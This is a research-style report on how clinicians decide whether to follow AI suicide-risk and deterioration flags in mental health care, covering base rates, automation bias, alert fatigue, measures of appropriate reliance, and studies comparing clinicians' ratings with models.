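# How clinicians calibrate their reliance on AI risk flags in mental health care

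## What a risk flag is and how a clinician can misjudge it

A risk flag in mental health care is a notice from a statistical or AI model that a patient may be at raised risk of suicide or is getting worse. Hospitals, clinics and online therapy companies generate these notices by running a model over information they already collect, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, patients' messages and the symptom questionnaires patients fill in during treatment. A clinician reads the notice and decides how to respond.

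Risk flags are appealing because many people who die by suicide saw a doctor not long before. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports that 77% had visited primary care in the preceding year. Clinicians have had risk questionnaires for about fifty years, but these predict suicide poorly, so researchers turned to machine learning. A flag has no effect until somebody responds to it, and a clinician can err by following a wrong flag or dismissing a correct one.

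### Three kinds of flag

Walsh and colleagues built a risk flag typical of those based on health records. When a patient checks in at one of the neurology clinics in their trial, a model estimates the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days from the patient's diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details. If the estimate reaches 2%, a notice appears on the neurologist's screen as a pop-up or a small icon. The neurologist, who is seeing the patient about something like headaches or a tremor, then has to decide whether to ask about suicide as well.

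Psychiatric clinics usually ask patients about suicidal thoughts already. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes the usual process in three large health systems. Patients fill in a depression questionnaire that includes one item about thoughts of being better off dead. Those who report frequent thoughts of this kind should get a fuller assessment, while those who deny them may not be assessed further. A risk score calculated from the health record can give the clinician a reason to ask again when a patient has just ticked "not at all".

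Some health services would like to use scores from patient records to decide who gets a hospital bed or intensive follow-up. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, separate this use from screening. The distinction matters because a false flag does far more harm if it leads to an admission than if it leads to a few minutes of awkward conversation.

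*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes software at the telehealth company Cerebral that searches patients' chat messages for phrases suggesting a crisis (suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury) and then scores the matches. Crisis specialists read the flagged messages and decide whether the patient needs help now. The specialist has an advantage over the neurologist because the evidence is on the screen. A specialist can see from the message that the software has flagged a joke, but no one can check a 30-day forecast by looking at it.

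Therapists get a third kind of notice, which need not concern suicide. The patient regularly completes a standard symptom questionnaire, and software compares the answers with how earlier patients progressed. If the symptoms are much worse than expected, the software marks the patient as "not on track". *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews this kind of system. The therapist then has to work out why the patient is not on track and whether to change the treatment. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (2024) lists some places to look: the working relationship between therapist and patient, the patient's social circumstances, and how intensive the treatment is.

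### What one flag is worth

An invented example shows how much a clinician can learn from a flag. Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients, and 500 of them will attempt suicide in the coming year. The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the group, is 0.5%.

The health system runs a model over everyone's records. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80%, so it flags 400 of the 500 true cases. Its specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 99,500 non-cases, or 4,975 people.

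| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 400 out of 5,375, or about 7%. A clinician who dismisses every flag will be right about 93% of the time but will miss all 400 true cases the model flagged.

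Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. The model classifies 94.9% of the 100,000 patients correctly, but a rule that predicts nobody will attempt suicide would classify 99.5% correctly while identifying none of the patients who do.

A 7% risk is about fifteen times that of the average patient in this health system and about seventy times that of a patient without a flag. It also means roughly twelve false flags for every true one. Twelve unneeded conversations are probably justified if they reach one person who is going to make an attempt, but twelve unneeded admissions are much harder to defend. Spittal and colleagues pooled studies that followed groups of patients over time and found that the models caught a little under half of the true cases, so the invented model is generous by comparison. They argue that real models are too inaccurate even for screening, and that everyone who comes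 to hospital after self-harm should get a proper assessment of their needs regardless of score.

Doctors often get this arithmetic wrong. In the classic test question, they must estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The answer is again about 7%, but von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, note that physicians often give the sensitivity, 80%, instead. In one experiment, described in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026), 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a similar problem wrong. Psychologists call this habit base rate neglect, because people attend to how good the test is and forget how rare the condition is. One proposed remedy is to count whole people, as in the table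 above.

The PPV also changes from clinic to clinic, even when the model stays the same. In the invented example, a flag is 16 times as likely for a true case as for a non-case (80% divided by 5%). Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPV that a flag with a similar ratio, 15, would have over one year in different groups. It was 0.15% for suicide in the general population, 7% for suicide after discharge from a psychiatric ward, and 74% for repeat self-harm among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves. A clinician who learned how often flags are correct in one of these settings would badly misjudge them in another.

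Someone also has to choose the threshold, the predicted probability above which the model flags a person. Suppose the health system raises the threshold, so that specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity falls to 50%. The model now flags 1,245 people, of whom 250 are true cases, and the PPV rises to 20%. Clinicians would find these flags much more believable, but the model now misses 250 true cases instead of 100.

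### Relying too much and too little

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what a person does with its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that reliance does not always match trust. For example, a clinician may distrust a system and still have to use it.

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong when one's own judgement was or would have been better. Under-reliance means setting aside advice that is right when one's own judgement is worse. Calibrated reliance means following a flag when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. (Model calibration is something else: the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of 100 patients scored at 3%, about three go on to make an attempt.)

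The phrase "as far as the available information allows" matters because nobody can pick out the 400 true cases from the 5,375 flags with certainty. A sensible decision to ask a patient about suicide is still sensible if the patient turns out to be fine. But the clinician can use facts that the model lacks. Suppose the record contains an overdose, and the clinician knows that this patient, who is 84, mixed up her heart tablets. That is a good reason to discount the flag. The computer log would look the same if the clinician had discounted it for a bad reason, such as having had a long day. Formal measures of reliance try to get around this problem, usually by recording what the person thought before seeing the advice.

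Automation bias is one route to over-reliance. It is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) quotes, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", meaning that they stop looking for themselves. Two sorts of error follow:

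- An error of commission is acting on a wrong flag. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, has in mind clinicians who do this while holding information that contradicts the advice.
- An error of omission is missing a problem because no flag appeared. In the invented example this could happen with any of the 100 people whom the model failed to flag, if a clinician took the empty screen as an all-clear and didn't ask.

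Omissions get less attention, probably because there is nothing to see, but they may do just as much harm. When prescribing software failed to warn of a dangerous order, participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) missed more errors than people who had no software. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) draws a similar lesson from cancer screening.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. Clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing many that needed no action, a pattern that could easily develop with twelve false flags for every true one. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors in Australia described several forms of it. Some no longer noticed the alerts. Others recognised an alert by its layout and closed it unread; one compared the job to "whack-a-mole". A few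 complained instead that working out what each alert meant took too much effort. Newton and colleagues conclude that fatigue comes in degrees and that researchers can't measure it from behaviour alone.

The obvious behavioural measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. For drug alerts it can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). However, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions that an override may be justified. In the invented example, a clinician with perfect foresight would dismiss 4,975 of the 5,375 flags, an override rate of 93%. A clinician who dismissed 93% of them at random would have the same rate but respond to only about 30 of the 400 true cases.

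Deskilling, the loss of unaided skill through working with an automated aid, happens more slowly. A psychologist who sees the software's suggestion first may stop forming her own hypotheses, and van Zyl worries that trainees may never learn to form them. The direct evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, so applying it to mental health is an extrapolation. If deskilling does happen, it would make over-reliance harder to spot, because following bad advice counts as over-reliance only if the clinician would have done better alone, and a clinician who has lost the skill would not have done better.

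The same clinician probably trusts risk flags too much with some patients and too little with others. For example, a psychiatrist might see three patients on a busy afternoon. A flag pops up for the first, a man she has treated for years. It has appeared at his last six visits, so she closes it unread, but this time he is in danger. The second patient is new. She would normally ask about suicide at a first appointment, but she is running late and the screen shows no flag, so she skips the question. The software marks the third patient as not on track. The patient explains that she filled in the questionnaire the day after her father's funeral, but the psychiatrist changes her medication anyway. Telling this psychiatrist to trust the software more might help the first patient, but it wouldn't help the third.

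*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) hints at the same mixture in medical students who diagnosed ear infections with help from a made-up AI. As a group, they were misled by the AI's wrong answers and also tended to stick with their own wrong answers when it was right. These are group averages, so some students may have made one mistake and others the other.

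### Why mental health is a hard setting

When a clinician and a model disagree about a psychiatric patient, there is often no test to show which of them is right. A radiologist who doubts a flag on a mammogram can look at the image again, and a biopsy will often show whether the flag was correct. In psychiatry, no biological marker is yet good enough for routine diagnosis of the broad syndromes, according to *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* (2026). Diagnosis depends on interviews and observation, and *Validated metabolomic biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* (2025) notes that two psychiatrists may disagree about the same patient.

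Waiting doesn't reliably show whether a flag was right either. Suicide attempts are rare and may come months after the appointment, and if a flagged patient stays well, the clinician can't tell whether the flag was false or the care worked. Walsh and colleagues found no documented suicide attempt in the 30 days after any of 596 flagged visits. Clinicians are working in a low-feedback setting, where people seldom learn whether a decision was right, so they have very little evidence for calibrating their judgment. Sánchez observes that they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's performance across a population.

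A clinician with 400 of the patients in the invented example would see about 21 flags in a year, and on average one or two of the flagged patients would attempt suicide. Even with the model working exactly as designed, about one in five such clinicians would, by chance alone, have no flagged patient attempt suicide that year.

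## How calibrated reliance is measured

A clinician who sees one or two true cases a year cannot tell from experience whether she follows the right flags. Researchers can judge this better in experiments, where they choose the cases and usually know the answers. They still have to decide what to measure, because a model's accuracy, people's stated trust in it and their use of its advice may not match.

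### Calibration, trust and behaviour

Model calibration concerns only the model, not how clinicians use it. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, one clinician may read every flag as a prediction that the patient will attempt suicide, while another ignores all of them. Clinicians can also use a poorly calibrated model sensibly. If they know its scores are three times too high, they can divide by three.

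Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their agreement with four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy," on a seven-point scale. Such answers are easy to collect, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed gathered ratings of trust, confidence or something similar.

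Self-report questionnaires are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. That measure counts following any advice, whether good or bad.

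### What acceptance rates leave out

Researchers can instead observe what people do. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch rate is how often people change their first answer after seeing that advice. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of their 22 experiments, and object that neither accounts for whether the advice was right. Override rates have the same problem. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues more generally that researchers often conflate how people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are.

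High agreement does not necessarily mean that the AI influenced clinicians. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies, which included readings of MRI scans, ECGs and X-rays. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied a lot between studies. Clinicians and the AI were judging the same cases, so they would often have reached the same answer separately. In the MRI study, the odds that a reader kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were nearly seven times the odds that correct advice led a reader to correct a wrong answer.

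*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) presents a simulator for testing diagnostic software before real psychologists use it. The study generated 480,000 simulations from 276 recorded interviews, and its main result is that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 23%. However, the simulated psychologists base their decisions on the model's own severity scores, some programmed biases and random noise, not on the patient's actual condition. The rise in acceptance therefore doesn't show whether reliance became better or worse calibrated.

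Logs from real clinics also do not show how clinicians respond when no flag appears, because there is nothing to accept or override. If a clinician stopped asking unflagged patients about suicide, her override rate would not change.

### Recording a first judgement

Most experimenters therefore borrow a design from psychologists who study how people take advice from each other. The participant looks at a case and commits to an answer, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used some version of this design. Schemmer and colleagues argue that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI's advice led a participant into a mistake or the participant would have made it anyway.

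On a yes-or-no question, a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Not all scoring methods exclude cases in which the clinician and the AI agree from the start. Suppose a clinician wrongly thinks a patient is safe, the AI wrongly agrees, and she doesn't change her mind. An older method, which ten of the 22 experiments used, counts this as over-reliance because her final answer matches bad advice. Excluding such cases seems more sensible, since her own judgement was no better than the AI's, but the AI's agreement may have stopped her from thinking again, and the exclusion would miss that effect.

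The other four sequences give two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm.

Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 60 and the clinician in the other 40.

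| | Clinician switches | Clinician holds firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician wrong at first | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| AI wrong, clinician right at first | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Her relative AI reliance is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Her final answer is right in 45 + 20 = 65 cases, more than the 60 she would have got right by always following the AI or the 40 by never following it.

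Her switch rate is also 65%, but we can learn very little from it. A clinician who chose 65 cases to switch at random would switch on about 39 of the 60 with good advice and 26 of the 40 with bad advice. He would be right in 53 cases, fewer than the 60 he would get right by always following the advice. A clinician who knew which advice was good, but had to switch 65 times, would switch on all 60 cases with good advice and only five with bad advice, and would be right in 95.

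The choice of denominator matters just as much. Suppose the first clinician also saw 300 cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start, and she kept her answer every time. Her agreement rate is now 365 out of 400, or 91%. A study could accurately report her 20 bad switches as an error rate of 50% of the cases in which the AI could have misled her, 20% of the disagreements or 5% of all cases.

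Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI normally classified 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose 16 on which it was right half the time. One group saw only the AI's classification, while the other also saw highlights on the words that contributed most to it.

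With the highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Trust ratings were 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

### Telling good advice from bad

People who saw no highlighting mostly ignored the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They held firm against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, so they gave in to it 28.1% of the time, almost the same rate at which they accepted correct advice (29.6%). Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the similar rates suggest otherwise.

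Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who supervise AI. They distinguish sensitivity, meaning how well a person detects the AI's errors, from response bias, meaning how readily the person reports an error on a given amount of evidence.

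Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the same idea to taking advice. Among cases of disagreement, the hit rate is how often a person follows correct advice, and the false-alarm rate is how often the person follows wrong advice. These are the two reliance ratios again, with the second turned round: the false-alarm rate is 100% minus relative self-reliance. Each rate is then converted to a z-score, its position on a normal curve, and the standard formulas are:

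discrimination (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell good advice from bad. A negative c means that they are generally ready to follow advice, and a positive c means that they are generally reluctant to. The clinician in the worked example has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, which gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of −0.34. The dice-roller has a similar c, −0.39, but a d′ of zero. Applying the same formulas to Schemmer and colleagues' group averages gives a d′ of about 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it. These rough figures suggest that highlighting made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad, which they could barely do without it.

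Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, by people ranging from dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists to members of the public looking for deepfakes. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it 34% of the time. They kept their own answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of 0.6, so people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and reluctant to change their answers, even though the AI was right in 77% of cases overall. People who were good at the task on their own did not use advice in a systematically different way from people who were bad at it.

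People's rate of appropriate reliance can rise just because they become more willing to follow an AI that is usually right, even if they are no better at recognizing its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The same explanations could do harm if the AI were usually wrong.

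### How much of the loss is avoidable

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) begin *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* with a contradiction in earlier experiments. People with AI advice often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet they lost points mainly by accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

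Their way out is to compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and always makes the better bet. In the worked example the comparison goes like this:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which is 60 right answers.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If every case contains enough information to show who is right, this is 100.
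- The restricted benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the clinician did, 65 times. This is the clairvoyant's 95.

The clinician scored 65, which is 35 points short of the benchmark. Five of those points are reliance loss, lost by following the AI too often overall. The other 30 are discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance between baseline and benchmark, here 40 points, to compare experiments.

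In practice, nobody could score 100. Suppose the only useful clue is the length of the patient's record. In 50 of the disagreements the record is long and the AI is right 45 times; in the other 50 it is short and the AI is right only 15 times. The best policy is to follow the AI on long records and the clinician's own judgement on short ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 right answers. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 65 times would average 74. Measured against what she could have known, the clinician's score of 65 is only 15 points short, rather than 35. She lost 6 of those points by following the AI too often and 9 by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it.

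Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people recruited online answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions rather than from following it too often. The main analysis assumed that every answer was fully knowable, which exaggerates what people could have achieved, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

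They also reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan. The AI in that experiment was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from knowing the participants' answers. Such an experiment is poorly suited to testing whether people can improve on an AI.

If clinicians follow flags too often overall, telling them how often the flags are right may be enough. If they follow the wrong flags, Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to succeed or fail. Their framework also scores decisions by their consequences rather than by the number of right answers, so researchers can give more weight to a missed crisis than to a false alarm, which matters when sorting patients' messages.

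### Advice that comes as a number

Many models give a probability, and a clinician may move part of the way towards it. The usual measure here is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a clinician first puts a patient's risk at 2%, the model's estimate is 10% and she settles on 6%, she has moved 4 of the 8 percentage points towards the model's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. The weight falls below 0 if she moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the model's.

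Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a typical weight of about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 among general practitioners who used an AI to judge cancer risk. They suggest that about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. But the formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a clinician who moved halfway towards the model's estimate would score 0.5 even if that estimate were mistakenly based on an overdose in someone else's record.

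Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone, then again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had a time limit for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

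The AI improved the experts' performance overall. However, in 7% of the AI-aided judgements, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues call this the rate of automation bias. It is a share of all aided judgements, so it resembles the 5% in the worked example more than the 50%, and it doesn't show how often experts followed the AI when it could have misled them. Some experts might also have changed their answers after the two-week gap without any AI, because estimating tumour cells by eye is notoriously inconsistent.

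The final estimates drew almost equally on the experts' first estimates and on the AI's. This pull towards a number already seen, called anchoring, grew stronger under time pressure. Bad reversals were no more common when time was short, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone, and more if they felt more confident while using it.

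### How the definition of trust changes the result

Researchers can also get very different rates of over-reliance from the same data. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, had three physicians assess AI answers to 315 clinical cases with images. For each case, the physician ranked answers from three systems by willingness to adopt them, without knowing which system had produced which answer. The "agentic" system could search the literature or use a clinical calculator, and it displayed those steps. The others were the same model without its tools and an older model that answered directly.

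Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if physicians ranked it first and as distrusted if they ranked it second or third. The agentic system, queried in June 2025, was right in 110 cases (34.9%). The physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers first, so the reported over-reliance rate is 23.9%.

The scale labelled only third place a rejection, so second place could also have counted as trust. The physicians ranked the agentic system second in 101 cases, and at most five of those answers were right. Counting these cases as trust would put the over-reliance rate between 71% and 73%. The physicians also judged the system's reasoning separately and preferred it in 265 cases. The system's answer was wrong in at least 155 of these, so a definition based on the reasoning would put over-reliance at 76% or higher.

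None of these figures clearly measures over-reliance. Nobody recorded what the physicians would have diagnosed on their own, and they had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong and they would have used none of them.

Forced ranking can also make physicians seem more distrustful than they are. The physicians "distrusted" 52.9% of the correct answers from the model without tools and 4.6% of those from the agentic version, but when both answers were correct, only one could be ranked first. An answer also counted as correct if the right diagnosis or treatment appeared anywhere in a list of up to five, so a physician might have had good reason to rank a correct answer low.

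### What routine care does not record

The more informative measures are also the ones that need the most data.

| Measure | Recorded first judgement | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Not needed | Not needed |
| Acceptance or override rate | Not needed | Not needed |
| Weight of advice | Needed, as a number | Not needed |
| The two reliance ratios | Needed | Needed |
| Signal detection, as Berger and colleagues use it | Needed | Needed |
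| Guo and colleagues' framework | Needed | Needed, with a value for each outcome |

Ordinary clinics seldom record what a clinician thinks about a patient before she sees the AI's flag. The alert typically appears first, and writing down an initial judgement for every patient would take time. It might also change how she responds to the flag. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an AI's prediction immediately, while others had to make their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and think the question needs another look. Until it is settled, results from studies that ask for a judgement before showing the AI's prediction may not apply to ordinary alerts.

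Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online workers as participants, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation.

In an experiment, researchers can establish the right answer in advance. In studies of fake hotel reviews, they know which reviews are fake, and in studies of clinicians choosing antidepressants, they can plant bad advice. With a real risk flag, even the patient's eventual outcome may be the wrong standard, because it would count most sensible decisions to ask a flagged patient about suicide as errors. A panel of experts could judge whether asking was reasonable, but someone would have to convene the panel and deal with its disagreements.

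Even with perfect records, the rarity of true flags would remain a problem. A clinician's relative AI reliance would depend only on true flags for cases she would have missed by herself. With one or two true flags a year, it would be 0%, 50% or 100% in a typical year, or could not be calculated because there were no such cases.

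## How accurate clinicians and models are, apart and together

A single clinician sees too few suicide attempts to learn how accurate her judgement is, but a hospital system that records thousands of ratings can measure how accurate its clinicians are. If clinicians are usually right where the model is wrong, they should overrule it often. Their judgement adds less if they are less accurate than the model or make mistakes on the same patients.

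### Clinicians' ratings at Mass General Brigham

Kate Bentley, Chris Kennedy, Taylor Burke and colleagues ran this test at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes the study. It covered 89,957 patients aged five and over, assessed by 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals between July 2019 and February 2023. Each clinician worked through a structured set of risk factors, protective factors and questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and intent, then rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers searched the records for emergency visits coded as a suicide attempt within 90 or 180 days.

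They scored the ratings by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who went on to attempt suicide had a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then built machine learning models from the 87 items clinicians had recorded during the same assessments.

| Setting | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' rating | AUC of best model |
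|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Results over 180 days were similar. In the emergency department, where the decision is often whether to send someone home, the clinicians' ratings were only slightly better than chance.

The clinicians had collected all 87 items the models used, and had also met the patients. The models' advantage must therefore come from how they weighed the answers. This advantage is no reason to skip the interview, which supplies those answers.

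The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians. A four-level rating puts many patients on the same level, and ties pull the AUC towards 0.5 even if the clinician could have ranked those patients by risk. Clinicians also act on their ratings, so if the care that follows a high rating prevents an attempt, the rating looks wrong in the data. Nobody knows how much of the gap these two effects explain.

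A higher AUC also doesn't mean that a flag is more likely to be right. Suppose each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the hospital sets the threshold for 95% specificity. By a rough calculation, the outpatient model would catch about 48% of attempts, with a PPV of about 1%. The emergency model would catch about 26%, but its PPV would be about 11% because attempts are 20 times as common there.

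Bentley and colleagues left open whether adding the rest of the health record would improve on the 87 items. They suggested showing clinicians the model's estimate immediately after the assessment, which would at least let clinicians form their own view first.

### What a "low risk" rating is worth

The US Veterans Health Administration, which also runs the REACH VET prediction programme, asks its clinicians for a similar judgement. After a structured evaluation, the clinician rates the patient's acute risk (the next few weeks) and chronic risk (the longer term) as low, intermediate or high. In *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025) linked 269,374 of these evaluations to death records. After 144 of them, the patient died by suicide within 30 days.

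| Acute risk rating | Evaluations | Suicide within 30 days | Rate per 100,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 186,743 | 73 | 39 |
| Intermediate | 63,282 | 47 | 74 |
| High | 19,183 | 24 | 125 |

Half of the deaths followed a low rating. The share seems to be higher in England, where 80% of the people in contact with mental health services who died by suicide had been rated low risk, according to *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, an account of national guidance by the training company NB Medical. The guidance calls this the "low-risk paradox".

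A large low-risk group can account for most of the deaths even when the ratings are informative. The veterans whom clinicians rated as high risk died at about three times the rate of those they rated as low risk, but the low-risk group was ten times as large.

The ratings were still weak predictors, with an AUC of about 0.60 based on the counts in the table, the same as in the Mass General Brigham emergency departments. Clinicians gave a low rating in 51% of the evaluations that preceded a suicide within 30 days and in 69% of the others. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.73, so a low rating should lower the estimated odds of suicide by only about a quarter.

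Suppose a clinician in the invented health system from the start of the report sees a flag with a PPV of about 7%, assesses the patient and rates the risk as low. If her rating is as informative as those of the veterans' clinicians, and her errors are unrelated to the model's, the patient's estimated risk falls to about 5.5%. A high rating would raise it to about 16%. Her general impression is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the flag. A specific fact, such as that the recorded overdose was a mix-up over heart tablets, can be a much better reason.

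After Saulnier and colleagues adjusted for the answers on the form, diagnoses and demographic details, the ratings no longer predicted suicide within 30 days, though they still had some predictive value over a year. Access to a firearm more than doubled the risk of suicide within 30 days. None of the 14 protective factors on the form, such as social support or hope for the future, made a clear difference in either period. Saulnier and colleagues suspect that clinicians give too little weight to factors like firearm access and too much to factors that don't predict suicide. But here too, patients with high ratings probably got more care, including hospital stays, which may have prevented some suicides.

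### Screening and a model together at Vanderbilt

Nurses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ask patients up to six questions from the Columbia scale, a standard screen for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. From June 2019, a model also calculated a risk score from the patient's past records at the start of each visit, but no one was shown the score. The same model later triggered the pop-ups in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) compared the nurses' screening, the model and several ways of combining them over 120,398 visits by 83,394 adults. Of these visits, 205 were followed by a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days.

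The model alone had an AUC of 0.73. A score calculated from the screening answers had an AUC of 0.82, and combining the two gave 0.88 or 0.89. Wilimitis and colleagues conclude that the two methods have complementary strengths.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the threshold. Among the top tenth of scores, the combinations had a PPV of 1.3% to 1.4%, against 0.5% for screening alone. But the screening score's "top tenth" actually took in about a quarter of all visits, apparently because so many patients give identical answers. At the top 5%, where the groups are the same size, the advantage disappears:

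| Top 5% of scores | Share of attempts caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17% | 0.6% |
| Screening alone | 73% | 2.5% |
| Combinations | 70–76% | 2.3–2.6% |

The model seems to have helped mainly with patients who reported nothing to the nurse. They accounted for about 30% of the attempts, and the screen can hardly distinguish between them. The combination with the highest AUC used the screening score for anyone who had reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour and the model's score for everyone else.

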